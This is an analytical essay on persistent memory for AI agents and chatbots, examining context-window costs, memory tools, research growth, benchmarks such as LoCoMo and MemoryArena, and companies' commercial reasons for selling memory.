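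The value of a saving this size depends on how heavily someone uses agents. At list prices for outside customers, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At that scale, even a fourfold saving, the low end of the range, would be worth some engineering.

### Would a longer context window be enough?

The argument for doing without memory is that if context windows keep growing, an agent could keep its entire history in context, as Altman imagined for a person's whole life. Windows of a million tokens are about 120 times as large as GPT-4's original one. Nobody would have to decide in advance what to keep, and summaries wouldn't leave out details that later mattered. This is a real advantage, because such omissions made summaries do badly in the MemGPT experiment.

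DeChant considered the idea in January 2025 and thought it unlikely to work, for three reasons. One was that rereading wastes tokens. The calculation above shows that this objection holds for long tasks, even with a steep discount, but it hardly matters for short ones. Twenty steps of the same size use 420,000 tokens, which cost $1.26 at the assumed price before any discount, and saving that amount wouldn't justify building a memory system.

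DeChant also pointed out that agents may eventually operate for decades, and that their histories would almost certainly be too long for any future window. If the agent in the example did one such job a day, it would produce 2 million tokens daily and 730 million a year. A million-token window would hold half a day's work, and another 120-fold increase would extend that to about two months. So for a busy agent, the objection is sound well before the agent has run for decades.

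This argument is much less convincing for a chatbot. A user who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would take 200 days to fill a million-token window. Assistant memory could therefore rely on long windows for quite a while if cost were no concern, but the company would have to pay for the model to process months of mostly irrelevant conversation even when a user only asked for a recipe.

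The remaining reason is that models may do worse on very long inputs. DeChant stated this reason the most cautiously, and later measurements have both supported and weakened it. In NoLiMa, a test that researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe published in February 2025, a model must find a fact in a long text to answer a question that shares almost no words with that fact. For instance, the text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the text was short and 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long. Most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy at that length, although all of them could accept at least 128,000 tokens.

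Newer models are much better at finding details in long conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76% on a test in which the model has to find one of eight nearly identical requests in a conversation of up to a million tokens and reproduce the answer to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 18.5%. Models are improving so quickly that it would be unwise to base a case for memory only on their difficulty with long conversations.

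Developers still plan around the loss of accuracy that occurs as a context window fills, commonly called "context rot". One recommendation is to use the smallest set of tokens that will do the job. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context editing*, irrelevant material also makes the model less focused. A debugging agent's window may contain five outdated copies of the same file, and a larger window could hold even more. A model that reads them all has more chances to rely on the wrong one.

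Two of DeChant's three reasons, cost and length, still apply well to agents, while the third, poor performance, has become less of an obstacle. Longer context windows reduce the need for memory in short tasks and ordinary chats. Changing the model's weights is another option, since knowledge stored there takes up no space in the window, but it has its own difficulties.

### How coding agents cope

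In practice, developers combine a long window with methods for keeping it from filling up. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new payment provider, a job that takes two days. With the default settings on Anthropic's platform for developers, as He describes them, the work might go like this:

1. The agent starts by reading its note files, such as CLAUDE.md, including any notes from earlier sessions.
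2. It opens files, changes code and runs tests, and all the results go into the window.
3. At 100,000 tokens, the platform begins to clear old results. It replaces each with a short placeholder but leaves the three most recent intact. The window still shows that the agent opened a certain file, so the agent can open it again if necessary.
4. If the window nevertheless reaches 150,000 tokens, the platform compacts everything in it, including the user's messages and any earlier summary.
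5. As it works, the agent adds to its notes, for example that refunds fail in the test system because of a currency setting, and that changing the date format didn't help.
6. The next morning a new session starts with an empty window. The agent reads its notes and continues with the refunds.
7. When the notes are too brief, it searches records of past work. Programmers already keep a dated history of every change to their code, usually with a sentence on the reason for it, and the software around the agent can also save transcripts of old sessions as files.

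Each method loses information in a different way. Clearing is the safest, because the agent can usually fetch the same result again. But the agent can't recover some results, such as the output of a test on a version of the program that no longer exists.

When an agent's context is compacted, someone has to decide what the summary should keep. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice to developers, Claude Code preserves design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. The company advises developers to start with summaries that capture everything relevant and only then trim them. That order makes sense because a summary that is too short may omit a fact that turns out to matter hours later, which is worse than wasting some money on extra length.

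Notes are the most compact of these methods. In He's example, the agent learns in one session that the killifish lives only four to six months, less than any other vertebrate. A one-line note keeps that fact for the next session, so the agent doesn't have to reread a 41,000-token document. But the agent has to recognise that the fact is worth writing down, and correct the note if it later proves wrong. Some companies now sell consolidation, which handles part of this upkeep.

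An agent can make up for some of these failures by searching the full record, which still contains what the notes left out. But, as with MemGPT's archive, something has to prompt the agent to search. Otherwise, it may repeat a repair that failed for a colleague in March.

Of these methods, only the notes and the searchable record are persistent memory. Developers need notes even within a single long task, because an agent can reread them after compaction and recover what the summary lost. Once a program can save notes, it takes little extra work to let the next session read them. Longer tasks have therefore indirectly encouraged persistent memory, even when a task could have finished in one session. This is probably the best technical argument for DeChant's forecast. As Herd had pointed out, persistent memory requires no breakthrough. It needs only text files and a model that is good at keeping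 notes.

### Anthropic's test of a memory tool

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released such a system for developers and reported how much it helped. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes two features. Context editing automatically clears old results. The memory tool gives the model commands to create, read, change and delete files in a folder that persists between conversations. The developer's own software carries out these commands, so the developer decides where to store the files and how long to keep them.

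Anthropic tried the features on a set of internal tests in which an agent has to search for information over many steps. It reported two results:

- Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline.
- Context editing and the memory tool together improved it by 39%.

Lesse repeated the 39% figure in her talk, but it doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. About three quarters of the gain came from just deleting old text, without the memory tool. That fits the view that a cluttered context window makes a model perform worse, although some runs may also have improved because they no longer ran out of room.

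Anthropic published no result for the memory tool alone. Adding it to context editing increased the gain by 10 percentage points, but its effect without context editing could have been larger or smaller. When old content stays in the context window, notes might help more because they collect the important facts in one place, or less because they add even more text.

The percentages are also ambiguous, since they could be relative gains or percentage points. If the baseline agent solved half the tasks, a relative gain of 39% would bring it to 69.5%, while a gain of 39 percentage points would bring it to 89%. If the gains are relative, the memory tool improved on context editing by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic did not disclose the baseline score, the number of tasks, or a margin of error, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

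In a separate test, a web search task of 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up. The saving is close to the estimate of about 77% for the first 100 steps of the hypothetical agent in the cost example, which supports the argument about cost.

Anthropic listed learning across sessions among the tool's benefits, but its published results don't show whether the memory folder already contained notes when each task began. This is the most important omission for the forecast. If the folder was empty every time, the agents used their notes only within a single task, and the extra 10 points are evidence only about long tasks. If it held notes from previous tasks, the extra points are evidence that an agent can learn from its own past work, which is the ability DeChant had in mind.

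## 2025 and 2026: how research on memory grew and what it studies

DeChant's premise that researchers were turning to memory has held up. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they released hundreds of papers on the subject in 2025. It is less clear whether memory research grew faster than the rest of AI research, and even less clear whether the papers had much to do with deployment.

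### Counting the papers

Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025, and the cumulative total rises fastest in 2025. If hundreds of papers appeared in that year alone, the collection must include only some of the research. Not all of it concerns persistent memory, since it also covers knowledge held in a model's weights and temporary results a model stores while processing text. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, also describes rapid growth from 2024 to 2025, with the caveat that its coverage leans towards recent papers.

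Nearly every topic in AI grew over the same period. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found that submissions to the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, rose by about 47% a year from 2022 to late 2025. At that rate, the number of papers on a topic doubles in about 22 months even if the topic's share of the field stays the same.

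Research on agents grew faster than that. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to sort 14,767 papers that introduce or update a test for language models. The share with tests for agents rose from 9% in early 2024 to 28% in 2026. Wang did not count memory papers separately, but their number would have multiplied even if memory only kept its share of agent research. The table compares these baselines with the number of surveys on agent memory.

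| What is counted | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 1.7 times |
| Papers with tests for language models, January to August | 1,683 (2024) | 5,734 (2026) | 3.4 times |
| Those with tests for agents, January to August | 152 (2024) | 1,624 (2026) | 10.7 times |
| Surveys of agent memory | at least 1 (2024) | at least 8 (December 2025 to October 2026) | uncertain |

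The conference figures come from ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). The eight surveys run from *AI Meets Brain* (2025) to *Learning to Remember* (2026).

The number of surveys has become a poor measure of interest, because a language model can write much of a survey. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that a detection program flagged 43.3% of computer science review papers from 2025 as AI-written, up from 7.4% in 2023. A second method gave a lower figure for 2025, 28.2%, but also showed a steep rise. Other kinds of papers are affected too, though less. Paper counts from October 2026 onward will be even harder to compare with earlier ones, because arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month. It had received a record 40,363 papers in September.

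Workshops are harder to produce by machine because people have to organise and attend them. In April 2026, ICLR hosted MemAgents, a workshop on memory for agents, in Rio de Janeiro. It was one of 40 workshops at the conference, and ICLR reported receiving 151 workshop proposals, up from 122 the year before. Database researchers have also taken up the subject. Li, Tian and Zhou (2026) presented *Data Management for Agentic Memory* at VLDB, one of the main database conferences.

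Memory was still a small part of AI research. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords among the conference's submissions, and memory isn't one of them. The least common of the eight appears on 329 papers, so no single keyword for memory appeared on more than about 1.7% of submissions. This is only a rough limit on the share of papers about memory, because the site counts "LLM" and "LLMs" as different keywords and probably splits terms for memory in the same way.

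Taken together, these figures make it likely that memory gained share, mostly because agents did. They don't support a precise growth rate.

### What 435 works study

*Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues that supplied the definition of a persistent system, is a better guide to what researchers study than to how many of them there are. Its corpus started with 97 recent surveys and papers close to the subject. Ding and colleagues followed citations two steps backwards and forwards from these, then ran 15 rounds of searches for work from January 2023 to June 2026. Two rounds on mainstream memory research added 147 works, eight more on subjects such as permissions, deletion and recovery from errors added 171, and the last five added only 20.

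They then labelled each work by the stages in the life of a stored record that it deals with. A work can have several labels:

- Retrieving records: 269 works (62%)
- Writing them: 200 (46%)
- Auditing how the agent used them: 88 (20%)
- Forgetting or deleting them: 66 (15%)
- Rollback, or undoing their effects: 27 (6%)

Rollback is harder than deletion. Suppose an agent that pays invoices stores the wrong account number for a supplier, copies it into a monthly summary, and makes three payments. Deleting the original record leaves the summary wrong and the money in the wrong account. To undo the mistake, the agent needs to know which summaries and actions depended on that record. It can correct a summary by itself, but it may not be able to get the payments back. The 27 works include all of these types of repair, but none reports how often recovery from a wrong record succeeds or what resources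 it requires.

Ding and colleagues call the corpus a "scoped map" rather than a census. They did not keep a full record of the papers they rejected early on, and they may have missed work that uses different terms. The labels also involve judgement. When a second person labelled 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on 82% of the labels for stages. They agreed less on rollback, which at least one coder marked on 19 works but both marked on only 11.

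Even so, the main finding is convincing, because no plausible relabelling would close a tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback. Many of the searches also targeted work on deletion and recovery, so a neutral sample would probably show an even wider gap. For the same reason, the corpus can't show how fast the field grew. The share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% for 2023 to 46% for 2026, but part of that rise may reflect what Ding and colleagues searched for.

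ChatGPT's first memory feature, which left most corrections to its users, had a similar imbalance.

### Structured stores: REMem

Much of the work on storing and retrieving memories aims to improve on a plain list of notes. Similarity search, as used in Smallville, can find passages about dentists, but it has trouble with a question like "How many times did Ana see the dentist between moving house and starting her new job?" The answer depends on the order of events that may be spread across five conversations.

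Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026), in *REMem*, built a system for such questions. It works in two phases.

In the indexing phase, a language model reads each conversation and writes gists, which are short dated sentences about single events. It converts "last Friday" into a calendar date. It also extracts facts in the form (subject, predicate, object), such as (Ana, moved to, Leeds), and attaches a date or period where it can. The program connects gists and facts in a graph and links gists with similar meanings. It keeps contradictory entries, so a later change of mind doesn't erase the earlier record.

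In the second phase, agentic inference, an agent searches the graph in several steps. For the question about Ana, it could look up the date of the move, then the start of the job, and then count the dentist visits between the two dates. Its tools let it search by meaning or keyword, restrict results to a period, follow links, and sort or count entries.

Shu and colleagues report gains of 3.4 points over earlier systems on recollection (recalling events and their circumstances) and 13.4 points on reasoning across events. The table gives the scores on all four tests, in percent. For REMem, it shows the better of two versions, and it leaves out results that used an additional prompting method.

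| Test | What it asks about | Best other retrieval or memory system | Model given the full text | REMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Invented conversations | 74.0 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| REALTALK | Real conversations | 59.5 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Complex-TR | Sequences of events in texts | 81.5 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| Test of Time | Sequences of events in texts | 70.3 | 79.7 | 93.1 |

On the two recollection tests, REMem barely beats a model that reads everything. LoCoMo has ten conversations with an average of 588 messages each. At MemGPT's estimate of 50 tokens per message, that is about 29,000 tokens per conversation, and a million-token window could hold more than 30 conversations of that length. For histories this short, the main reason to use a memory system is to save tokens. On the reasoning tests, REMem scores 8 and 13.4 points higher than the model that reads everything, which is good evidence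 that organising events by time helps with questions that take several steps.

REMem stores gists of events with their dates, participants and places, which comes close to the what, where and when that DeChant requires of episodic memory. But its tests use other people's conversations and written accounts, so they show how well an agent can reconstruct events from text, but not whether it can learn from its own experience, such as failed attempts to repair a program.

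### Training a model to manage its notes

REMem's designers decided what the system should write down. Other researchers train the model to make that decision through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Huang and colleagues describe a shift from rules written by hand to this kind of training.

Memory-R1, a system from 2025, was the first to apply a method called GRPO to commands that add, update and delete notes, according to *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?*, an online overview made up of machine-written paper summaries. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Each attempt i receives a reward r_i, and the program calculates how much better or worse it did than the group:

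A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

In the example of the user who told a chatbot that they were vegetarian and later started to eat fish, the model makes four attempts at updating its notes, and after each one it must answer whether the user would eat a steak. In two attempts, it changes the old note to "eats fish but no meat", answers correctly and receives a reward of 1. In the third, it deletes the old note and records only that the user eats fish, and in the fourth, it makes no useful change. Both lead to a wrong answer and a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the two successful attempts and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the weights to make updates like the successful ones more likely.

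Nobody has to label the right note in advance, which is useful because people often can't tell what will matter later. The drawback is that the reward comes only after someone asks a question. If the question had been about salmon, the attempt that deleted the old note would also have earned a reward.

After training on only 152 examples, Memory-R1 scored 28.5% higher on LoCoMo than MemoryOS, one of the systems that further developed the comparison with operating systems. The scores are F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The overview also reports that models trained this way on texts of 30,000 tokens still did well on texts of more than 400,000, so the skill seems to carry over to longer histories.

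The model's weights change during training, before release, and what it learns about a particular user afterwards goes into its notes, so this is not weight learning in the sense used here.

### Turning past runs into skills

Notes about events become more useful to an agent if it can turn them into reusable procedures, often called skills, that it can apply to new tasks and sometimes share with other agents. *From Storage to Experience* dates this as a coherent line of research to the second half of 2025, later than the work on storing conversations.

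MACLA, another 2025 system in the same overview, builds procedures from records of earlier runs and refines them by comparing successes with failures, without changing the model's weights. For example, an agent doing household chores in a text simulation might put a cup in the cupboard in one run but fail in another because the cupboard was closed. Comparing the two runs suggests that the procedure should require opening the cupboard first.

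MACLA built its store of procedures in 56 seconds and averaged 78.1% on four sets of tasks, better than some models ten times as large. It reached 90.3% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a related method, lets a model maintain a store of notes. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

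These impressive results come from tasks that are unusually well suited to memory. The same systematic search solves every Game of 24 puzzle, so an agent with one good note can solve nearly all of them, and household simulations repeat the same few actions. An engineer's problems vary much more from one to the next. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may repeat a procedure from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits, which is one of several ways memory can make results worse.

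Skills are nonetheless closest to the benefit DeChant expected, since an agent with them can do better because of what it did before.

### What the benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems. LoCoMo, from 2024, has been the main benchmark in much of this work. Its 1,986 questions cover details of ten invented conversations, such as when something happened or who was involved. When it came out, models trailed people by 56% to 73%.

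By February 2026, better memory could add little to scores on the benchmark. REMem scored 77.5%, and a model given exactly the right messages for each question scored 81.0%, so perfect retrieval would add only 3.5 points in that setup. The remaining errors come from how the model uses the messages or from the scoring.

The score depends heavily on how answers are graded. The 77.5% comes from a language model that judges whether each answer is correct. The same answers score 41.3% on F1, partly because a correct answer can use different words from the reference. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertised LoCoMo score if the company doesn't name the measure.

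LongMemEval, from 2025, tests whether an assistant can extract information from a long chat history and combine details from several sessions. Shu and colleagues consider most of its questions fairly simple, because the system only has to find the right passage once.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, wrote that researchers had tested memory less than reasoning and planning because they lacked benchmarks for it. Their benchmark covers four abilities, including accurate retrieval, and none of the methods they tried mastered all four.

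MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether an agent acts on what it remembers. Its tasks extend over several sessions, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might learn on Monday that a customer's computers can't run a certain database, then have to choose software for that customer on Thursday. LoCoMo would include a direct question about which database to avoid, but on a test like MemoryArena the agent has to realise without being asked that Monday's discovery matters. The overview reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on recall tests failed badly on MemoryArena.

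By early 2026, the best systems were close to the limit on at least one standard test of recall, but action that depends on memory remained difficult. The results on action matter far more for agent memory. Models have improved considerably since then, and newer ones may do better on MemoryArena, but a high LoCoMo score would not be evidence that they do.

Benchmarks also influence what researchers study. A new method needs a score to improve on, and LoCoMo provides one that a small team can try to beat in days. Ding and colleagues list conversational memory first among the largest subject areas, and it also has the best-known tests. They found very few works on rollback and no shared benchmark for it. Part of this correlation arises because researchers write benchmarks for subjects they already care about. But once a popular test exists, publishing a three-point gain on it is easier than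 defining success for a problem nobody has measured.

### Why researchers study memory

In their papers, researchers usually justify work on agent memory by pointing to longer tasks and to the human mind. Huang and colleagues write that agents on realistic tasks face more information than any context window can hold. Tang, He and colleagues also start from the limited window in *LLM Agent Memory*. *MemAgents Workshop at ICLR 2026* (2026), a report by MCML, the Munich research centre whose members helped to organise the workshop, says the workshop focuses on agents that perform long tasks.

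*AI Meets Brain* gives the other reason, arguing that neuroscience and research on agents have missed chances to learn from each other. Designers seem to take ideas and vocabulary from the analogy with human memory and drop it when something else works better. Shu and colleagues cite the finding that people rely more on the gist of an event than on its exact wording, and REMem stores gists. But it also keeps every contradictory entry and filters events by exact date, which is more like a database than human memory.

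Researchers also cite failures in real systems as a reason to study memory. The organisers of MemAgents' *Workshop on Memory for LLM-Based Agentic Systems* point to agents already at work in robotics, on the web and in software maintenance. Some research examines products directly. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts, 96% of which the system had created without telling the user. Other research does not examine commercial products. LoCoMo's conversations are synthetic, and Shu and colleagues compared REMem with the free versions of two memory systems, Mem0 and Graphiti, instead of the commercial ones.

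Two other motives rarely appear in papers' introductions but are easier to check. One is the low cost of memory research. Universities can't afford to train a leading model, but Memory-R1 needed only 152 training examples, MACLA built its memory store in under a minute, and three researchers at one university wrote the benchmark that tests four abilities. A doctoral student can take an existing model, change how it keeps notes, and have a publishable result within months.

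The other influence is company money. Three of REMem's eight authors work at Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software and could clearly use an assistant that remembers a client's past years. Start-ups that sell memory systems also publish research. These affiliations show commercial interest, but not whether the university researchers would have chosen a different subject without it.

Longer tasks and successful products fit the timing of the growth much better than ideas about human memory or the low cost of experiments, which both came too early to explain it. Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory in 1972, and researchers could already experiment with other people's models when Park and colleagues built Smallville in 2023.

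### Did research lead to products?

If research attention leads to deployment, the papers should come first. The dates give a mixed picture.

| Period | Research | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Smallville and MemGPT | |
| 2024 | An early survey of agent memory; LoCoMo | ChatGPT's saved memories, announced in February and available to free users by September |
| First half of 2025 | Growth in papers accelerates | ChatGPT draws on all past chats from April |
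| Second half of 2025 | Learning from experience becomes a distinct subject | Anthropic's memory tool for developers in September |
| 2026 | At least six more surveys, MemAgents and MemoryArena | OpenAI's new memory system in June |

The argument that research led to products rests on two prototypes from 2023, Smallville and MemGPT. Both existed before OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature, and MemGPT became a commercial platform. But the first version of ChatGPT's memory kept a short list of notes, which needed neither Smallville's scoring formula nor MemGPT's archive. The prototypes may have encouraged OpenAI, though it could easily have built such a list without them.

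Most papers on assistant memory came after the product. Millions of people could already use saved memories when the growth in research accelerated in 2025, so that growth can't have caused the launch. More likely, the launch attracted research. The audit of ChatGPT's entries needed users who already had entries to examine, and Ding and colleagues describe work on personalisation as growing fast in 2025 and 2026. Some of those papers may have improved later products, but OpenAI's announcements don't describe its methods in enough detail to show this.

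Agent memory followed a different course. Research on learning from experience took shape in the same half-year in which Anthropic released its memory tool, so neither had much time to cause the other. A common cause would explain this timing. The obvious candidate is longer tasks, which fill context windows in both companies and laboratories. The rapid rise in tests for agents also fits this explanation.

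The dates of announcements and papers can't settle the question, because companies work on products for months before announcing them and researchers often begin a paper long before posting it. A researcher may also have heard about a product from a friend who worked on it. Monthly counts of papers on each kind of memory would help, but the effect of demand for products would still be hard to separate from that of longer tasks, because the two rose together.

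Even so, the inference in DeChant's abstract looks weak. In January 2025, assistants with memory were already available, so growing research attention added almost nothing to a forecast about them. For agents, the attention was a reasonable sign that people expected memory to be useful, but the length of tasks that agents could complete was a more direct sign. The attention also did not lead quickly to episodic memory. In February 2026, after a year with hundreds of new papers, Shu and colleagues still described agents' memory as mainly semantic and wrote that agents could not yet recall and reason over their past interactions effectively.

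## 2025 and 2026: why companies sell memory

DeChant's forecast depended on companies wanting to sell memory, and they did. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have all added memory features since ChatGPT introduced its first, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. In July 2026, Kumari's *AI memory explained* described memory as a way for Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta to set themselves apart from rivals.

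Companies may expect several benefits from selling memory. Users might stay because they like being remembered, or because leaving is a nuisance. Businesses might pay for agents that retain information about their work, and stored details might help companies sell subscriptions, goods or advertisements. These motives favour different kinds of memory, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

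### Do users stay longer?

People don't have to explain the same things again to an assistant with memory, and the time they save may make them more likely to renew a subscription. There is decent evidence that having to repeat themselves annoys people. *PAIR* (2026) describes a trial of a companion agent that responds to users' emotions, in which twelve participants reported that it forgot things. One had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day.

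It is harder to show that memory makes people keep using an agent. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a paper on the same agent, found no reliable change in how often people used it over two weeks. Users' ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The paper links their engagement mainly to growing familiarity with the agent's responses, and credits memory with making the agent feel more personal.

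In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory by randomly assigning people to one of three chatbots. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another received a summary of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

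The people whose chatbot had memory noticed the personalisation, but they didn't feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful than the control group did. Closeness and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than memory. About 10% of participants dropped out, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the groups.

This is the best experiment on the question, but it may understate how much memory helps a product. The researchers set a new topic every day, so participants had less reason to repeat themselves than someone who returns to the same project for months. They also paid participants $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing, so people had a reason to stay whatever they thought of the chatbot.

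Payment records cover much longer periods. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses credit and debit card data on 174 million US consumers up to April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a median of 91% for companies that sell software to businesses, but that figure is based on revenue, so the two are only loosely comparable.

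The bank PNC drew a more cheerful conclusion from its own data. CBS News reported its finding that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. If subscribers cancel at a constant rate and stay for seven months on average, one in seven cancels each month, and the share left after a year is:

(6/7)^12 ≈ 16%

That is slightly below the range Egan and colleagues found. PNC's average may be too low if it counts subscriptions that are still running, but seven months doesn't suggest strong loyalty. None of these figures separates customers who use memory from those who don't. A company could test whether memory keeps customers by switching it off for a random group of users and comparing their six-month retention with that of other users.

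### What it costs to leave

Memory could also keep customers who would prefer to use a competitor. Counterpoint Research's *Is Memory the New Moat for AI Chatbots?* argues that a rival can match a chatbot's abilities but not what it has learned about its user. Tunguz's *Era of AI Lockin* compares memory to airline reward programmes, which give people a reason to stay even if another product is better. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI companies have an interest in believing that customers will be hard to lure away.

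The size of the obstacle depends on how much the old assistant knows. Suppose it has learned 60 useful things about a freelance translator, such as her rates and each client's preferred spellings, and she needs two minutes to explain each one to a rival. Rebuilding then takes R = 120 minutes. If the rival's better model saves her g = 3 minutes a day, she breaks even after:

D = R / g = 120 / 3 = 40 days

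Whether she should move depends on how long the rival stays ahead. If her old provider catches up after 30 days, she will have spent 120 minutes to save 90. Egan and colleagues find that the abilities of the leading models have so far converged, so a lead may not last long. Even two hours of explaining could therefore be enough to keep her with her current provider.

The example exaggerates what she would lose in one respect, because she could keep the old assistant for translation and try the new one on other work. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and found that about 43% deliberately gave different tasks to different assistants. Four in five had tried a second one.

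Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) go further in *Beyond Benchmarks* and call switching costs negligible, since 82% of their respondents used two or more assistants. They recruited mostly through online technology forums, so their respondents probably switch more readily than most people. Using two assistants also doesn't show that giving one up would be easy. Each holds only part of what the user has said, which may be partly why people keep both.

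Users' behaviour around new releases is better evidence. Egan and colleagues find that switching rises when companies release major models, which suggests that a better model often outweighs what the old assistant remembers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of US consumers paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and June, even though ChatGPT had offered memory for about two years by then.

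Some of those customers may have had political reasons. In March, many US users were considering a move from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Letem světem Applem's *Claude na lovu uživatelů!* (2026), a Czech article. The card data also exclude users of the free versions. Memory may still keep some people from switching, but the effect can't be very strong among paying customers.

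### Tools for taking memories along

Companies that want to win customers have a reason to make moving easier. In March 2026 Anthropic made Claude's memory, until then a paid feature, available to free users and added a tool for importing memories from other chatbots. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* sets out the procedure:

1. The user copies a prepared request from Anthropic and pastes it into the old chatbot.
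2. The old chatbot lists what it knows about the user.
3. The user pastes the list into Claude's memory settings.

Anthropic advertises that this takes less than a minute. If the translator then spends ten minutes checking the list and 24 minutes explaining 12 things missing from it, she spends 35 minutes in total instead of 120. She breaks even after about 12 days instead of 40.

The quality of the list depends on the old chatbot. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced Google's tool on 26 March. The tool also accepts a file with the user's entire chat history, so Gemini can still find details the list omits, such as the hotels a user compared for a trip to Barcelona. At launch, the tool wasn't available to business accounts, users under 18, or anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google later extended it to British users (*Gemini launches new personalisation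 features in the UK*).

ChatGPT had no built-in way to import memories from Claude, according to MemoryPlugin's *Switch from Claude to ChatGPT without starting from scratch*. MemoryPlugin has an interest in pointing this out because it sells a product that fills the gap. But leaving out an import feature would make commercial sense, since a market leader gains less from easy switching than its challengers do, and ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of the users in Zou's survey. Users can still copy memories into ChatGPT by hand.

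Plain text makes moving easier still. A programmer can copy a CLAUDE.md file and give it to another company's agent. Developers who use Anthropic's memory tool already keep the files on their own systems. This helps only people who have access to the files, and it doesn't help much if the notes refer to tools or commands that the new agent lacks.

Regulators could require companies to hand over stored memories in a form that other companies can read. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The future of generative AI is personal* (2023) asked whether personal AI would trap users or let them take their data along. More recently, ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* urged policymakers to encourage profiles that can move between services. Such rules would matter most where a company doesn't want to release the memories it holds. Competition has already given consumers a fair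 amount of portability without such rules.

### Agents that keep a company's knowledge

Businesses have more to gain from memory than individuals do, because much of what their employees know isn't written down. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. Frontier connects the agents to databases, customer records and internal programs, and gives each one its own identity and permissions. The agents "build memories" from past interactions, and OpenAI (2026) expects these memories to improve their performance over time. OpenAI also promises "durable institutional memory" on its product page.

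This is agent memory, the kind DeChant mainly had in mind. An insurer's agent might learn from one claim that a certain repair firm always sends its photographs late, and wait two days before asking for them the next time that firm is involved. A new employee would take months to pick up many such details, and a model without memory would never learn them.

HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers for OpenAI's Frontier. Their interest is not clear evidence of demand for memory, because Frontier also offers security controls, connections to other software and help from OpenAI's engineers. In OpenAI's main example, agents read logs, documents and code to find the cause of a failed hardware test in minutes instead of about four hours. An agent could read that material without remembering any earlier failure.

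Salesforce and Microsoft are selling their own agents, which work inside the software that already holds a customer's data. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) describes Frontier as an apparent bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise". TechTarget observed that nearly every large business software supplier had been making similar claims for the previous year.

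OpenAI also has a financial reason to want this position. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are so similar and so easy to swap that competition will push the price of using them down towards the cost of running them. Business software has avoided this for decades, with gross margins of 75% or more, partly because customers find it hard to leave. AI companies will therefore try to create switching costs. The argument rests mostly on the history of industries such as railways and telecommunications, so it is better evidence of what companies have reason to attempt than of whether they will succeed.

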